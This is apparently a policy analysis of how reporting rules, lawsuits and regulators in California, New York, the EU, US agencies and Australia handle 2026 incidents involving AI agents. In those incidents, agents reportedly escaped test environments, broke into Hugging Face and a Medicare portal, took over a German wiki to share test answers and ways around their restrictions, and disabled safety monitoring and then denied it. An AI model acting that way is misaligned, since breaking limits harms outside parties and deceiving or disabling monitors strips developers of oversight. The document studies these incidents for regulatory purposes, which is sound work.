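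Two other incidents are harder to settle. In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers. They used it to swap test answers and tricks for getting around their restrictions, and left about 18,000 messages there, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers revealed the takeover on September 4.

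Three days later a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received an incident report. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and The Star both took this to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Two news agencies' accounts of a spokesperson's answer are probably the better evidence, but they don't resolve the contradiction. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The timing matters because the takeover happened in the spring, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

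If OpenAI reported the wiki incident, it may have done more than the Act required. Hennis compared the incident with the four harms and found no good match, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account pointed to a breach of rights obligations, and messages on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm to property. The Code may have made a voluntary report easier, because its signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

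### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download shared code for the Ruby language. On September 11, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

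OpenAI's defence is more factual than legal. It said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the security flaw. If OpenAI's account is correct, none of the four harms occurred and there was probably no cybersecurity breach either. If the researchers are correct, the agents attempted a break-in, but a failed attempt is only a near miss. OpenAI could therefore have decided that it had nothing to report, whichever account is correct.

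Another explanation, from Euractiv, is that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, since the Hugging Face attack seems to be the worst of its known incidents. This fits badly with the reports from Reuters and The Star, because a company with a high threshold would have had no reason to report the wiki. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be, so OpenAI may be deciding case by case.

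A Commission spokesperson reportedly confirmed that there was no report from OpenAI, but did not say that one was required. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, makes the stronger claim that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report.

The Commission received no report in May that OpenAI's agents were outside their test environment and probing a public registry. That report would have been more valuable than the one it did receive, because it would have come about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

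### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026, on the legal site Lawfare) argues that the Act did require a report of the Hugging Face attack but may not require one for future incidents. The subtitle is "If We're Lucky", and luck matters because Article 3 defines a serious incident by its consequences. The agents happened to obtain private data, and if those data included personal records, taking them arguably breached EU data protection obligations. The cost of cleaning up dozens of servers might also count as serious harm to property.

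Whether the regulator learns about a misaligned agent can depend on what the victim kept on its servers. If the same agents had escaped in the same way and entered the same servers but found only public files, the attack would have been equally alarming evidence about the model, but the duty to report it would have been much weaker.

Küsters, by contrast, thinks the July attack probably fell outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's research model was unreleased, and the test was internal.

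The exemption does not cover real-world testing, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) notes, and the escape could count as such testing because it reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that somebody sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The Commission also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, potentially including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run. That supports early oversight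 of models intended for the market, but it does not settle how the Act treats a research model that a company never intends to sell.

The best reply applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke Into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe. The exemption covers only activity before a model is on the market, so OpenAI already had duties under Article 55 for Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

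OpenAI probably owed a report in July, because Sol was involved and data was stolen. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous the agents were. If OpenAI had used only the research model, Küsters's argument would be hard to rebut, so the legal duty to report is weakest for the newest and least understood models.

### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. By August 26, with this legal question still unsettled, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered security, independent external testing, and the monitoring of models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to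 Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

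According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions are better than the ones the reporting rules would have prompted. Asking for the number of incidents includes those that a developer decided were not serious. A model can also become harder to monitor without harming anybody, so a serious-incident report might not cover the change. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, so a company risks a fine by answering evasively, which it may not by failing to send a report.

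But the requests came in October, after the attacks and after outside researchers had exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Before then, the office would not have known what to ask about. It was still assessing the replies as of December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

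### The five questions in Brussels

The AI Office usually acts on a report from the developer, who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The office can also act on news coverage, as it did over RubyGems, and the Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert it to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel can send an alert before anyone has been harmed, but its experts must first see some evidence of the risk, and developers hold most of the evidence about models in testing.

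If the Commission's reading of the Act is right, the office can examine much more than products on sale. It can request documents and access to a model to run its own evaluations. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation" built on concepts such as placing on the market.

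Its staff seem to recognise misalignment when they see it. Regnier told reporters that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently", whereas California's spokesperson spoke of cybersecurity incidents. But when the new powers took effect, the unit responsible for them had only 36 people, according to The Next Web. That is a small team for incidents as large as the Hugging Face attack, whose outside investigators needed AI agents to get through the records.

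On paper, the office can require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the maximum fine would far exceed the $1 million maximum under SB 53. Soares reports that the office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 93 of the Act provides for this, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market.

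Withdrawal would still have done little in July, because the model had never been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut a model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. That would have been a sensible response to the events of May, if the office had known about them and had its enforcement powers by then.

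The office is rewarded mainly for showing that companies comply with the Act and, because its work also includes innovation, to some extent for promoting European AI. It has less reason to find out why an agent misbehaved and tell other developers. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU scheme doesn't require anyone to investigate incidents independently or routinely share lessons across the industry.

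The possible case against OpenAI and Anthropic could change those incentives. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Such a case would depend on what the companies should have foreseen rather than how much damage their agents did, so the Commission could bring it even after an escape that harmed nobody. The research exemption would be an obstacle to such a case, however.

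## Reporting rules triggered by what an AI system does

In California and the EU, whether OpenAI had to report its agents depended largely on what they happened to damage or steal, whereas a behaviour-triggered rule depends on how the agents acted. In October 2026 three US agencies published a behaviour-based definition in voluntary guidance for AI developers. New York's legislature had passed a bill with a similar definition sixteen months earlier, but the state switched to California's approach before the law took effect.

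### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits, whether or not anyone is harmed. The limits must serve either to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. They can be implicit, so an operator doesn't need a written rule that an agent sent to fix software must stay out of other companies' servers.

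"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action, so the definition excludes most misuse. For example, if a criminal has planted a backdoor in a model (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave), whatever the model does in response to the trigger counts as instructed.

A reporting rule for uninstructed behavior is harder to apply when the operator's instructions are loose. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Nobody told the agents to change the monitoring, so "uninstructed" is the more natural reading, though a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's staff had, in a sense, instructed them.

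Anthropic has also blamed unclear instructions for one of its own incidents. CFO Dive quotes the company as saying that its model Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That sounds more like careless deployment than misalignment, but it could still be a control incident because the definition includes implicit limits. This definition is sensible for a reporting rule, since a developer can establish that an agent exceeded its limits long before anyone agrees on why.

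An event counts as a near miss if it poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, even if the agent did nothing wrong. For example, an engineer might find an unguarded route from a test environment to the internet and close it before any agent uses it.

One event can be both a control incident, where an AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. The July attack was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident, while a thief who copies a customer database causes only a cybersecurity incident.

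The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident does not require harm either. It includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system and violations of an organisation's acceptable-use policies. Security teams were therefore already used to recording events that caused no harm, so the agencies started with experience that California's emergency office and the EU's product regulators lacked.

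Even so, NIST began with a definition based on harm. In May, Raunak and Cihon's working definition counted an AI system's action as an incident only if it resulted in harm, although they counted an attack on an AI system as soon as it put the system in jeopardy. The agencies dropped the harm requirement for control incidents only after the escapes that summer.

The change has not spread evenly. NIST's November summary of the May workshop still describes the subject as attacks on AI systems and "harms" from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The press release for the guidance (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that falsifies its own logs meets the definition in the guidance but might not meet the one in the press release. A network defender would already look for all three of NSA's examples (unsanctioned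 network activity, data theft and system compromise). This is weak evidence of mission lock-in, since a press release is only a summary, but lock-in would produce this kind of narrowing.

### What the agencies borrowed and what they added

The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of it builds on an incident-response guide for ordinary cybersecurity that NIST (2025) had revised the year before. A bank's security team would recognise the advice to run drills and restrict each agent to an approved list of network addresses.

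Other practices are specific to agents. The agencies tell developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, to use computing infrastructure once and discard it. Both measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to keep a message board. The agencies also tell developers to watch for ways an agent could copy its model's weights or run a model unmonitored, and to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws "frequently". Finally, they advise giving agents instructions that clearly state the limits of their task. This is one of the few preparatory steps without a reference to existing cybersecurity guidance, probably because defenders don't give instructions to human intruders.

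*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, the president of METR, had told Congress that developers do almost exactly this in testing because there is too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. A security team that can isolate a laptop on its own may lack the authority to stop a training run.

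Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is meant especially for models that are not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. The duty to report under the EU's AI Act is most doubtful for these models.

In the reporting stage, the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. None of this is compulsory, so a developer can decide that a control incident has occurred, write it up for its own engineers, and tell nobody outside the company.

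There is also no general federal reporting duty that the definition could easily be attached to. CISA is preparing a rule that would require reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

Congress could create a reporting duty through *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated July 22, the day after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill lists critical safety incidents in nearly the same order as SB 53, but it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, counts three of the bill's four triggers as requiring no harm. Under this wording, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July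 attack.

### New York's change of mind

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version's definition of a safety incident listed a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Senator Wiener's vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, had used much the same list.

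The behaviour also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A developer would therefore have had to show that a strange act in a laboratory made such harm more likely. This would have been fairly easy for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had shown both the ability and the tendency to break into servers without permission. It would have been much harder for an agent that lied about a test result.

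Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the new definition closely follows the one in California's SB 53. The definition no longer includes autonomous behaviour, and it covers loss of control and deception of the developer only under the same conditions as SB 53. New York made this change about two months before OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board.

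The final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. A developer must report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* rightly presents both the shorter deadline and the lower standard of proof as improvements on California. But the lower standard of proof does not expand what a developer must report. If the Hugging Face attack happened again in January 2027, New York would face the same argument about deception that California did.

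New York could correct this more easily than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can make rules directly, while California depends on recommendations to its legislature. According to Wiley, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may require additional reports and may accept compliance with federal guidance in place of some of the state's reporting duties. The office could try to make autonomous behaviour reportable again by rule, but a developer might challenge the rule because lawmakers had just removed that provision. Accepting the October guidance would be simpler but would achieve less, because it would give developers another way to meet their existing duties without requiring them to report more.

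### Five events under three definitions

The OECD classifies events that caused harm as incidents and events that could cause harm as hazards. An agent that disables a safety monitor has created a hazard, and so has a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a patient who ignores it. Because these categories do not distinguish a system that made a mistake from one that worked around its operator, a government looking for misalignment would have to sort the hazards again.

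The table applies the Californian, European and federal definitions to five events. The EU entries assume that the AI Act covers the model.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state; the deception clause is arguable | Probably reportable, because the agents took private data | Control incident |
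| An agent weakens a safety monitor and denies it | Reportable only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable without one of the four harms | Control incident, if "significant" |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | Probably not reportable, unless it counts as loss of control | Reportable, if the chatbot directly or indirectly led to the death | Probably not a control incident |
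| An agent tries to leave a test environment and a gateway stops it | Not reportable | Not reportable, though signatories of the Code of Practice must consider it in their risk planning | Near miss |
| A criminal directs a model to break into a company | Not reportable below the catastrophic thresholds | Reportable, if it leads to one of the four harms | Not a control incident, because someone instructed it |

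California's column has no clear "yes". The European and federal definitions lead to different answers for most of the events because the EU classifies events by the damage they cause, while the federal agencies classify them by who initiated them.

A behaviour trigger can miss cases like the suicide. A chatbot that encourages a desperate person to self-harm may have crossed no limit set by its operator, and it may not be an agent at all. Raunak and Cihon's working definition in May would have covered the case, since they listed encouraging self-harm as a kind of malfunction. A government needs harm triggers as well as the October definition, because the definition alone would miss some of the worst things AI products do.

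### The case against behaviour triggers

Business groups asked California for clear rules, but the terms "significant uninstructed actions" and "implicit policies" are not very clear. In the table, the agent stopped by a gateway counts as a near miss because the control held, but someone could argue that it broke an implicit policy by attempting the action. The agencies have left common severity scores for future work. For now they ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

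It can also be unclear whether an AI system caused harm. A court may need years to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death, while a log may show within an hour that an agent switched off a monitor. Rules triggered by behaviour are vague mostly because they try to describe all misbehaviour in one sentence, and a list of specific acts would be easier to apply. US aviation rules list events, such as a flight-control failure or a fire in flight, that aircraft operators must immediately report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, even if everyone lands safely. A list for AI could start with disabling a monitor, leaving the assigned network, copying weights and falsifying a log.

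Security specialists have looked to aviation for a model before. A 2021 workshop at Harvard, described in the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, considered how to create a body that would investigate cyber incidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes.

Reporting rules could also produce too many reports. According to Johnson, many of the AI companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. If each escape produced a report, a small state office could not keep up.

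Aviation receives far more reports than that. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send roughly 100,000 confidential reports of near misses and mistakes a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. At least two analysts read each one. The comparison somewhat understates the work of reviewing AI incidents, because a pilot's report is a short account by someone who was there, while the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had 1.2 million message-board entries. But a first report about an agent could also be short, and an agency could request the logs only when it wanted them.

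The rule could also leave out events in which the safeguards worked. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, covers serious harm that was avoided only because of "circumstances unrelated to the safeguards", such as the conduct of a third party. The British test in which an agent invented identities to push malicious code and a software maintainer refused it fits this description if the code could have done serious harm to national security or public safety. The drawback is that a regulator would not hear about an agent that a gateway stopped, even if the agent tried the same gateway four hundred times.

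How much information an agency should collect depends on what the reports are for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying cyber reporting to public policy purposes, and the same approach would help with reporting on AI systems. An agency needs a few reports within hours to warn other companies about an attack in progress. Learning whether agents are becoming more deceptive takes many more reports, which can arrive monthly.

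The hardest objection to answer is that a behaviour trigger gives developers a reason not to look for the behaviour. Often only the developer can discover that an agent lied in a test, whereas an injured person will usually complain, and Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself. If every discovery brings a report, a phone call from a regulator and perhaps a lawsuit, the easiest way for a developer to avoid them is to monitor less.

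Aviation faced a similar problem. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which cannot punish anyone, took over collecting the reports, and it removes the names from them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents.

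This protection would be worth copying for AI, but it would not be enough. Pilots know when they have nearly hit a mountain, and airliners must carry flight recorders whether or not the airline wants the data. An AI developer, however, can choose how much of its agents' activity to record and review. A reporting rule triggered by an AI system's behaviour therefore also needs a duty to monitor that behaviour. OpenAI proposed such a duty to California in August.

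The aviation scheme also takes reports from individuals, so an airline cannot withhold them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but the internal team that saw OpenAI's agents misbehaving in late May had no equivalent of NASA to report to.

OpenAI has since shown that a company can describe this kind of behaviour without waiting for harm. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one batch of its voluntary disclosures. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This weakens the argument that such incidents are too vague to report, since OpenAI evidently has some way of recognising them.

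OpenAI's disclosure of 19 cases is limited evidence on whether voluntary disclosure is enough. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and the public heard about them months later, too late for an early warning. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether 19 is most of them or a small sample. Outside researchers brought to light both the takeover of the German wiki and the suspected attack on RubyGems.

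## Consumer protection, nuisance and data-breach law applied to AI agents

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's emergency office had already concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Bonta sued under California's nuisance statute, which dates from 1872, and its Unfair Competition Law, whose forerunner dates from 1933. Neither law mentions AI. By then, the federal consumer agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic on similar grounds. Australia's government had also learned, three months late, that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website.

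### The unfair-competition claim

The Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the state need prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The Attorney General does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but one common test weighs its harm against its usefulness. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Hacking laws, which seem the most relevant, generally require that somebody knowingly broke in, and it is hard to say who knew when the agents picked the target themselves.

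Much of the case therefore depends on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to build the continuous monitoring system described in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety plan. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such plans, so they can't easily avoid this kind of claim by promising nothing.

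According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public does not know what these incidents were, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a forbidden web page. But even minor incidents could help the state's case if OpenAI knew about them while assuring people that its tests were under strict control.

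A trial would need to resolve how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's published account, its own alarm went off on July 19, a day before staff connected the two events.

### Public nuisance

A nuisance in California can be anything that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of their property. It becomes a public nuisance when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a town's river.

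*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's way of testing models is itself the nuisance, because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The complaint says that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. OpenAI could reply that most people have not felt any effect from its agents, whereas in a nuisance case over a polluted river, the river is already polluted. To show that the danger is continuing, Bonta lists other targets, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information.

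Past cases support both sides. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in people's homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. That ruling helps Bonta prove knowledge, since he alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It helps him less in proving harm, because the paint was already in the houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing of lawful products. California's courts do not have to follow Oklahoma's, but OpenAI's lawyers will presumably cite the case.

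The nuisance claim is probably weaker than the deception claim, but it is better suited to preventing another escape. The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which means removing the danger. A company that loses a deception case could correct its statements without making its testing any safer.

### What the state wants

According to Headwaters Wire, the state is seeking an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum under SB 53. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court counted individual pieces of misleading marketing when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson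 & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants.

For misalignment, the injunction matters more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models that it has never released. The two laws Bonta chose lack the limits that caused most of the trouble in applying SB 53 and the EU's AI Act to the July attack: a computing threshold, a list of qualifying injuries, and an exemption for research before a product goes on sale.

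Bonta also had recent examples to work from. On June 1, five weeks before the attack began, Florida sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT, using deceptive-practices and nuisance law among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of those states' accusations echo claims against Meta that were settled in August. Attorneys general had therefore brought similar cases over social media and chatbots before they had to deal with agents. The scaffolding effect is especially useful here, since Bonta sued four months after the attack, while any change to SB 53 has to wait for the legislature to meet in 2027.

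### Blaming the company instead of the machine

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This comes close to alleging negligence, although neither of the two claims he brought is labeled negligence.

Bonta's approach has advantages. A court does not have to decide what an agent wanted, and OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The approach also draws attention to the decisions that people made in May, June and July, which the researchers from METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out of their inquiry. The complaint also addresses misalignment. It says that the models behave unpredictably and often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks, which Bonta uses as evidence of what the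 company knew.

But he treats misalignment as a known hazard, like a dog with a history of biting, so liability depends mainly on whether the developer contained it. OpenAI could answer most of the complaint by building a test environment that no agent could leave. The agents inside might still falsify their logs and look for ways to cheat, and a later version might do the same while working for a customer. The foreseeability argument is also weaker for stranger behaviour. If a model deceived its developer in some new way despite every reasonable precaution, the developer would have a good defence, even though a regulator would badly want to know about the deception.

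OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has since the attack published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Making the point about other labs in court is risky, even if it is fair, because a problem every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

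In a separate lawsuit filed on November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and have no reliable way to control them. That is nearly a definition of misalignment, and it would still be true of a model in a perfect test environment. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property themselves, which the law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004.

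Such lawsuits may also discourage openness. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring, and a research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the complaint uses both documents. Neither of the laws Bonta relies on offers protection comparable to what pilots get when they report to NASA.

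### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

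The requests for marketing materials and privacy policies reflect the FTC's experience in consumer protection. Federal law lets the agency act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deceptive practice misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair one causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. It still has to connect the danger to consumers, which is easy for a chatbot but harder for an unreleased research model.

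The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general bans, but its settlements can be demanding. For about two decades it has used the same law against companies with poor data security, and its settlements often require regular outside assessments for 20 years. A similar settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could introduce the independent checks that California's legislators removed from SB 53, if the assessors examined how models behave as well as who can access company systems.

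The FTC's power to order companies to answer questions for a study may suit misalignment better than an investigation does. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency do this without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, about companion chatbots. It could also ask every large developer how often its agents disable monitors or leave their test environments, and publish the totals.

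### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

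| Stage of the delay | Dates | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents as they run |
| OpenAI had recorded it but told nobody in Canberra | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | A duty to notify the victim |
| Services Australia had an email, but senior officials did not know | September 10 to 19 | 9 days | A known contact for AI incidents |

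Australia's data-breach law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to that information and serious harm is likely. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. Services Australia held the data here, so any duty to notify would have fallen on it rather than on OpenAI. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, so on OpenAI's account, Services Australia had no duty to notify under this law either.

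Legislators wrote breach-notification laws for thefts by strangers, and had no reason to expect an intruder who knew more about the break-in than the victim and was willing to talk. California's law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that owns or keeps the data, so Hugging Face was responsible for sending any notices owed to people whose information the agents took in July. Even if the Australian agent had copied patient records, Services Australia could not have reported a breach it had not noticed. A rule requiring developers to tell the owner of any system their agents entered without permission would fill this gap, and it would apply whatever the agents found there.

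OpenAI's email also made the event look ordinary, like something a helpful security researcher might report. OpenAI sent it to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, described a "security vulnerability", and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Staff found the email about a day and a half later, in a routine sweep, and spent the following days checking whether the flaw was real. That was the correct procedure for a flaw, but no one on the receiving end was responsible for noticing the more unusual news that an agent doing ordinary research had responded to a refusal by breaking into a government server.

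In this case, political embarrassment did more than the data-breach rules to prompt a response, which came quickly once senior politicians knew of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). According to Information Age, the government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

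### The five questions for general-purpose law

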